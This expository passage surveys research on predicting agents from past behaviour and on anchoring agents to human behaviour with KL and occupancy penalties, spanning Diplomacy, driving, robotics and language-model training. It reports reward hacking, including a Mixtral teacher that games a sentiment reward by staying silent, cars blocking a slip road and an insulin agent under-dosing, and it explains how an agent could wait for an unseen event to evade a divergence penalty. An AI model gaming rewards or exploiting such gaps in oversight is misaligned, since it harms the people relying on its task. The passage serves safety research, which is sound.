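Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well even a perfect observer could predict an agent after conditions change. They assume the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and always takes the action that is best according to this model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about what each action leads to in the original environment. The observer knows how often every outcome follows every action there, which is far more than most people could learn by watching, but she does not know the agent's internal model.

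According to the main theorem, when a change fixes some feature of the environment at a particular value, the observer can rule out an action only if some other action would beat it under *every* internal model that fits what she has seen. To check, she assumes that in all the cases she has no evidence about, the other action has the worst possible results and the action she wants to rule out has the best. If the other action still wins, the agent will not take the one she is testing. Otherwise, at least two internal models fit all her observations but lead to different choices.

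Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original hospital, 40% of patients have the first of two blood pressure levels. At that level, A works for half of them and B works for all. At the second level, each treatment works for a third. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to the first level, so it seems obvious to predict that the AI will choose B.

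But nobody has seen how the treatments work on the other 60% of patients once the second drug has changed their blood pressure. If B failed for all of them, it would work for only 40% of patients overall. If A succeeded for all of them, it would work for 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the hospital's data equally well:

| Internal model | Expected success of A | Expected success of B | Choice |
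|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell which of these the AI has learned, however many patients she watches it treat in the original hospital. The result depends on how familiar the new condition is. If a share $p$ of the original patients already had the first level of blood pressure, with the same success rates at that level, she could rule out A when

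$$p > 0.5\,p + (1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ was more than two-thirds.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further, but they widen when less is known about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Prediction also gets harder if the agent's goal only resembles the one the observer has been measuring, although she can still put some bounds on her predictions if she knows how closely the two goals are related.

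These limits apply to certainty, so an observer who thinks some internal models more plausible than others could still predict the AI's choice correctly most of the time, as Jha and colleagues' program did with scripted agents. The theorem covers every internal model that fits the data, including ones that no real training process would produce. But the unlikely cases may be the ones that matter for safety, and a long record of expected behaviour can't rule them out.

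The theorem also gives a reason to explain an agent's plans to people who have watched it for a long time. In the hospital, an observer doesn't know what the AI believes about patients whose blood pressure the second drug has changed. If the AI reported that belief truthfully, the observer could predict its choice before the AI treated any of them.

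## What changes when the agent is held close to what people themselves do?

Explicability compares an agent's behaviour with what people expect of it, while another group of methods compares it with what people would do in its place. The latter methods are attractive mainly because the data already exist. Hardly anyone records what onlookers expect, but game servers and cars with sensors record what players and drivers do, and a program can learn a policy from those records without questioning anyone.

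The two reference points coincide when an observer expects the agent to act as a person would, for instance because she can't tell that it is a machine. They differ when she knows what the machine can do. Suppose a worker sorts about 10 parcels a minute and everyone knows that the machine beside her sorts about 30, with both rates normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the machine works exactly as people expect, its divergence from their expectation is zero, but its divergence from human conduct is $(30-10)^2/(2 \times 5^2) = 8$ nats. If it slowed down to match the worker, its divergence from human conduct would be zero and its divergence from people's expectation would be 8 nats.

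People may also hold machines to different standards. Niszczota (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people how appropriate various choices were in two economic games about dividing resources. When the recipient had no say, people judged offers from machines less appropriate than offers from humans, although the most common judgement stayed the same. People were judging what is proper rather than predicting behaviour, but the results suggest that a machine could copy human behaviour exactly and still not do what people want.

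### Searching with an anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted game-playing programs that were both strong and human-like. Programs that learn by playing against themselves often make moves that people find hard to understand, while programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the experts they learned from. The researchers therefore first trained an *anchor policy* $\pi_0$ to imitate human games, then searched for a policy that maximises

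$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $u$ is the expected reward. This is the earlier trade-off with human conduct in place of an observer's expectation.

In chess and Go, they used a standard tree search that already contains a similar penalty. The search repeatedly explores the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n_a + 1},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of the move, $n_a$ counts how often the search has tried it and $N$ is the total for all moves. A large $c$ keeps the search close to the anchor.

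The search made the program stronger and more human-like. For chess players rated around 1900, the anchor's top move matched the player's actual move 53.2% of the time, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. For professional Go players, the figure rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that plans can predict them better than one that only imitates. With suitable values of $c$, the searching program also won more than 85% of its games against the anchor, but when $c$ was too small, its accuracy fell below the anchor's.

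Diplomacy is a harder test because it involves cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and winning is very hard without help from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from moves.

For this game, Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL, which repeatedly simulates the current turn. After each simulated round, it updates every player's policy by the following rule, in the notation of a later paper:

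$$\pi^{t}(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \pi_0(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}.$$

$Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that action $a$ would have earned against the other players' moves in the rounds so far, and $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero. As $\kappa$ shrinks, the policy approaches $\pi_0\, e^{Q/\lambda}$, the closed-form solution to the single-choice problem, except that $Q$ now depends on other players whose policies are also changing.

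At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the anchor. At $\lambda = 0.001$, its score was about 5% higher and its accuracy about 6% higher than those of search without a penalty. A mild penalty therefore did not lower the score in this test, probably because a player who keeps to human conventions cooperates better with human-like partners.

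### Diplodocus plays people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into self-play training and tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, against people. They also replaced piKL's single weight with a range of weights, to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees.

On each turn, Diplodocus works through four steps:

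1. A neural network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The program draws a weight for each player, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and uses the update rule to choose a move.
3. A second network estimates the value of the resulting position, and the program updates its averages and repeats.
4. Diplodocus plays its own move using a low weight, normally 0.0001.

The last step means that Diplodocus models the other players as more human-like than itself. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth an extra 0.05 of the final score. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rule gives B a probability of 0.15. At 0.01 the probability is 0.94, and at 0.0001 it is practically 1, so the anchor affects only the choice between moves of almost equal value. Diplodocus stays near human play mostly because of its training, which shaped the moves it considers and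 how it values positions. On the first turn, it uses $\lambda = 0.01$ to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. The players knew that a program was present but not which player it was, so they had reason to expect everyone to act like a person. This is close to the ideal case, in which what people do matches what they expect the agent to do.

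| Program | How its training used human games | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor for every player, weights 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor for every player, weights 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitators, with no penalty on itself | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 32 |

An average player would score about 14%. DORA ranked low even though it had played very well against copies of itself and an earlier version had reached superhuman strength in two-player Diplomacy. This shows how poorly conventions learned in self-play can transfer to people. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

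It is less clear that Diplodocus did well because it behaved like a person. BRBot had learned how people play but had no incentive to play like them, and it scored only 4 points less than Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of about 6 on the difference. Among a population of computer players the gap was much wider, with Diplodocus-High scoring 28% and BRBot 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to better modelling of the other players, who blunder less than a pure imitator does. The tournament did not separate the advantage of predicting what people will do from the advantage of playing as they would.

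Neither study asked people to predict the program's next move. The accuracy figures measure how well the program predicts people, which is only indirect evidence that people could predict the program. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied piKL to the cooperative card game Hanabi and kept the same anchor throughout training to stop play from drifting away from human conventions.

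### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Drivers also depend on conventions. Cars trained only with copies of themselves may settle on driving very close together, because each copy reacts in the same way, but human drivers would find this dangerous. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play with a small penalty for leaving human driving data. The anchor came from 30 minutes of recorded driving, and the only reward was for reaching a destination. They minimised

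$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual training loss.

In new traffic scenes, where the other cars replayed recorded human driving, the penalty cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars that reached their goal from 67.4% to 76.3%. On the training scenes, at $\lambda = 0.06$, the cars' average distance from the recorded human positions fell by 60%, while the share reaching their goal fell by one percentage point. The anchor reached its goal only about half the time, so reinforcement learning corrected many of its mistakes.

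*SPACeR* (2025) used a much larger model of human traffic as the anchor, with separate weights for reaching the goal and for driving like a person. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead tested how little human data would be enough. They trained each policy on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, and added a penalty of 1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table gives failure rates among replayed human traffic.

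| Human driving data | Method | Collisions where the car was at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data brought most of the benefit, though the cars also left the road more often. The remaining collisions were less severe. Without the anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% with it.

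The anchor also slowed the cars, raising their average finishing time from 38 steps (3.8 seconds) to 64 (6.4 seconds). Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so an ordinary agent hurries, whereas human drivers mostly want to arrive on time. Other road users also expect the human pace, but in the parcel example the same kind of penalty would have slowed the machine for no good reason.

Replayed traffic gives human-like driving an unfair advantage, because the recorded cars were responding to a human driver and can't respond to the agent. If the agent hurries ahead, the other cars don't make room for it. Cornelisse and colleagues partly correct for this by counting only collisions that the agent caused, but they acknowledge that replays are a substitute for real people. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

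Cars that resemble human drivers more closely do not necessarily drive better. SMART, the imitation system, had the highest realism score, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for self-play with an anchor and 0.680 for self-play alone, but it caused more collisions than the anchored cars.

### Choosing only among human movements

A designer can also restrict the agent to human-like movements, which removes the need for a penalty. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated robot hand in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. They cut human demonstrations into overlapping segments of nine actions. A neural network learned to represent each segment by the nearest entry in a short list, called a codebook, and to rebuild the segment from that entry and the hand's current state. The agent then used ordinary reinforcement learning to choose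 codebook entries instead of single actions, and carried out all nine actions rebuilt from each entry before choosing again.

The next table shows the effect on RLPD, the strongest of the three learning algorithms tested. Similarity compares the agent's sequence of states with human runs withheld from the program. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the human runs as the human runs are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than an agent acting at random.

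| Task | Success, RLPD | Success, with codebook | Similarity, RLPD | Similarity, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 96% | 93% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Hammer a nail | 100% | 56% | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Twirl a pen | 62% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Move a ball | 14% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Guo and colleagues write that similarity to human movements improved without a significant sacrifice in success. This claim is fair for the door task but not for the hammer task. The two weaker algorithms succeeded more often on average with the codebook, so human movements can help an agent that has not found a good method of its own and hinder one that has.

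Nineteen people then watched pairs of videos and picked the one they thought showed a human. They wrongly picked the RLPD agent 24% of the time, and 39% of the time when it used the codebook. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. They recognised RLPD partly because it opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling.

### An imitator that can't rule things out

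Most of these methods keep the agent close to a learned imitator, which can behave differently from the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit the difference.

Suppose that in some new situation no person would do X. An imitator trained on nothing similar has too little data to rule X out, and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that always does X then has a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from people. If X earns enough reward to outweigh the 4.6 nats, the agent will do X.

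An agent that behaves strangely may incur a significant penalty only at the start. A predictive model bases its forecasts on what has happened so far, so after a few strange actions it assigns a higher probability to more of them. The agent can then continue the strange behaviour with almost no further penalty, however long it lasts.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour. It gives each explanation a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The proof has three steps:

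1. For every explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event $E$, and then predicts near-perfect pursuit of reward.
2. If $E$ has never happened, no data can favour one explanation over the other. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight of the first, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch.
3. An agent that waits for $E$ and then pursues reward therefore has a total divergence of at most $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

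If describing the switch takes 30 bits, the total is at most 21 nats, whether the agent then takes a hundred actions or a million. More data from people helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The reasoning resembles Bellot and colleagues' theorem about predicting agents, since in both cases past behaviour does not determine behaviour under new conditions.

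Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably.

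A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's worries with repeated silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time and rated the original more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. Training had made the teacher easy to predict but bad at teaching, which is a risk of low-entropy objectives.

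The experiment supports only part of the theory. The teacher fell silent because silence is a simple pattern that earned a decent reward, but this does not show that pursuing reward is a simple pattern. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also that their idealised imitator is unrealistic. They argue in reply that if even a perfectly careful reasoner can't rule out bad conduct, better imitators may not solve the problem.

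The penalty in the driving studies may be even weaker against new kinds of behaviour. It uses the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, so an agent that copies the anchor half the time and otherwise does something to which the anchor assigns zero probability has a divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Under $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0)$, the same agent's divergence would be infinite.

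Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It considers every still-plausible explanation of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates how likely a person is to do something, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to people. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to people could limit how far an agent surpasses them.

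### Small changes in action, large changes in state

An agent can also stay close to a perfect record of human actions and still reach states that people never reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) illustrate this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated diabetes patient. The agent's reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy does. Each dose looks similar to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

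For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a carer's doses close 1% of the gap between the patient's glucose and its target at each step. Random variation in her doses also moves the level, with a standard deviation of 1 unit per step. Over time the level stays around the target, with a standard deviation of 7.1 units. An agent that follows the same rule but gives slightly less insulin adds 0.2 units to the level at each step. The agent's action probabilities overlap almost completely with the carer's, with a divergence of $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ nats per step.

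But the glucose level keeps rising until the 1% correction cancels the extra 0.2 units, which happens 20 units above the target. This is 2.8 standard deviations above the level the carer maintains. The divergence between the two distributions of glucose levels is $20^2/(2 \times 7.1^2) \approx 4$ nats, 200 times the divergence between the actions.

The action divergence would also add up to a large total over a long run, but so would the money saved on insulin, so a longer run does not change which is larger. If the agent saves 0.1 points per step, a penalty on actions deters it only when $\lambda$ is above 5, while a penalty on glucose levels deters it when $\lambda$ is above 0.025.

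Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with earlier steps counting for more:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}.$$

They aim to prevent *reward hacking*, which they define relative to a trusted base policy. The designer has a proxy reward that correlates with the true one in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy earns the agent less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, cars rewarded for high average speed blocked a slip road so that the motorway traffic could flow freely.

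If the correlation is $r$, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the agent's own states and actions. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the designer can be sure of any real gain. The formula also gives the penalty a natural weight, which most of the methods described so far lack, but someone has to estimate $r$ without seeing the true reward.

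The chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the agent always does something that has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 1,000. This partly addresses Cohen and colleagues' concern, because an agent would gain much less from the tiny probabilities that an imitator assigns to actions out of uncertainty. The chi-squared divergence doesn't help when the imitator gives a bad action a substantial probability.

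No formula gives the occupancy measure of a large neural network policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. The agent loses more reward when the second network can distinguish them more easily. The table gives the median true reward for three tasks, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) |
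|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the penalty on actions prevented a disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while the penalty on occupancy achieved most of the possible gain. In the pandemic task, neither penalty came close to what an agent could achieve with the true reward. The researchers chose the best weight for each method by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do.

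Occupancy has an advantage for predictability because onlookers often see where an agent ends up but not the probabilities behind its choices. However, a version that counts only states can't distinguish a robot that patrols clockwise from one that patrols anticlockwise, even though a person watching could.

### Can any weight work?

Later research has extended and challenged the method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition of a proxy and applies robust optimisation, which means planning for the worst case among several possibilities.

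*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) asks whether a suitable weight exists at all. The test compares three policies in small grid worlds: a safe one, one that hacks the reward, and an ideal one trained on the true reward. A useful weight has to rank the ideal policy above both of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed rewards are 5 for the safe policy, 8 for the ideal one and 20 for the hack, and that the ideal policy has a divergence of 1 from the safe one and the hack a divergence of 3. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if

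$$8 - \lambda > 5, \quad \text{so } \lambda < 3,$$

and it beats the hack only if

$$8 - \lambda > 20 - 3\lambda, \quad \text{so } \lambda > 6.$$

The paper found that in many cases no weight satisfies both conditions. Closeness to a safe policy helps only when bad behaviour is much further from that policy than good behaviour is, relative to the reward it gets. The same is true of closeness to what people do. If the best way to do a task is as unfamiliar as the worst, a penalty that blocks one will tend to block the other.

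### What language-model developers do

Developers of language models have long used a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but the reference policy is usually an earlier version of the same model. That version learned largely from text written by people, so the penalty ties the trained model to human behaviour only indirectly.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy are the same, because the reply leads to no later states. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to diverge once models began to use tools and hold long conversations. An agent that becomes slightly more likely to delete files may soon be working in a directory with very different contents. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) still gives the standard objective for tool-using agents as reward minus a KL penalty on the model's output, measured against a reference model that has the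 same tools.

Not all leading language models are now trained with such a penalty, although Cohen and colleagues reported in 2024 that all of them were. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty was meant to prevent reward hacking, and notes that recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes leave it out.

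*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the model and its reference would not both fit in the memory of two processors. Its training still limits how far each update can move the policy. But many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change, and without the reference model, the training program cannot measure the total change.
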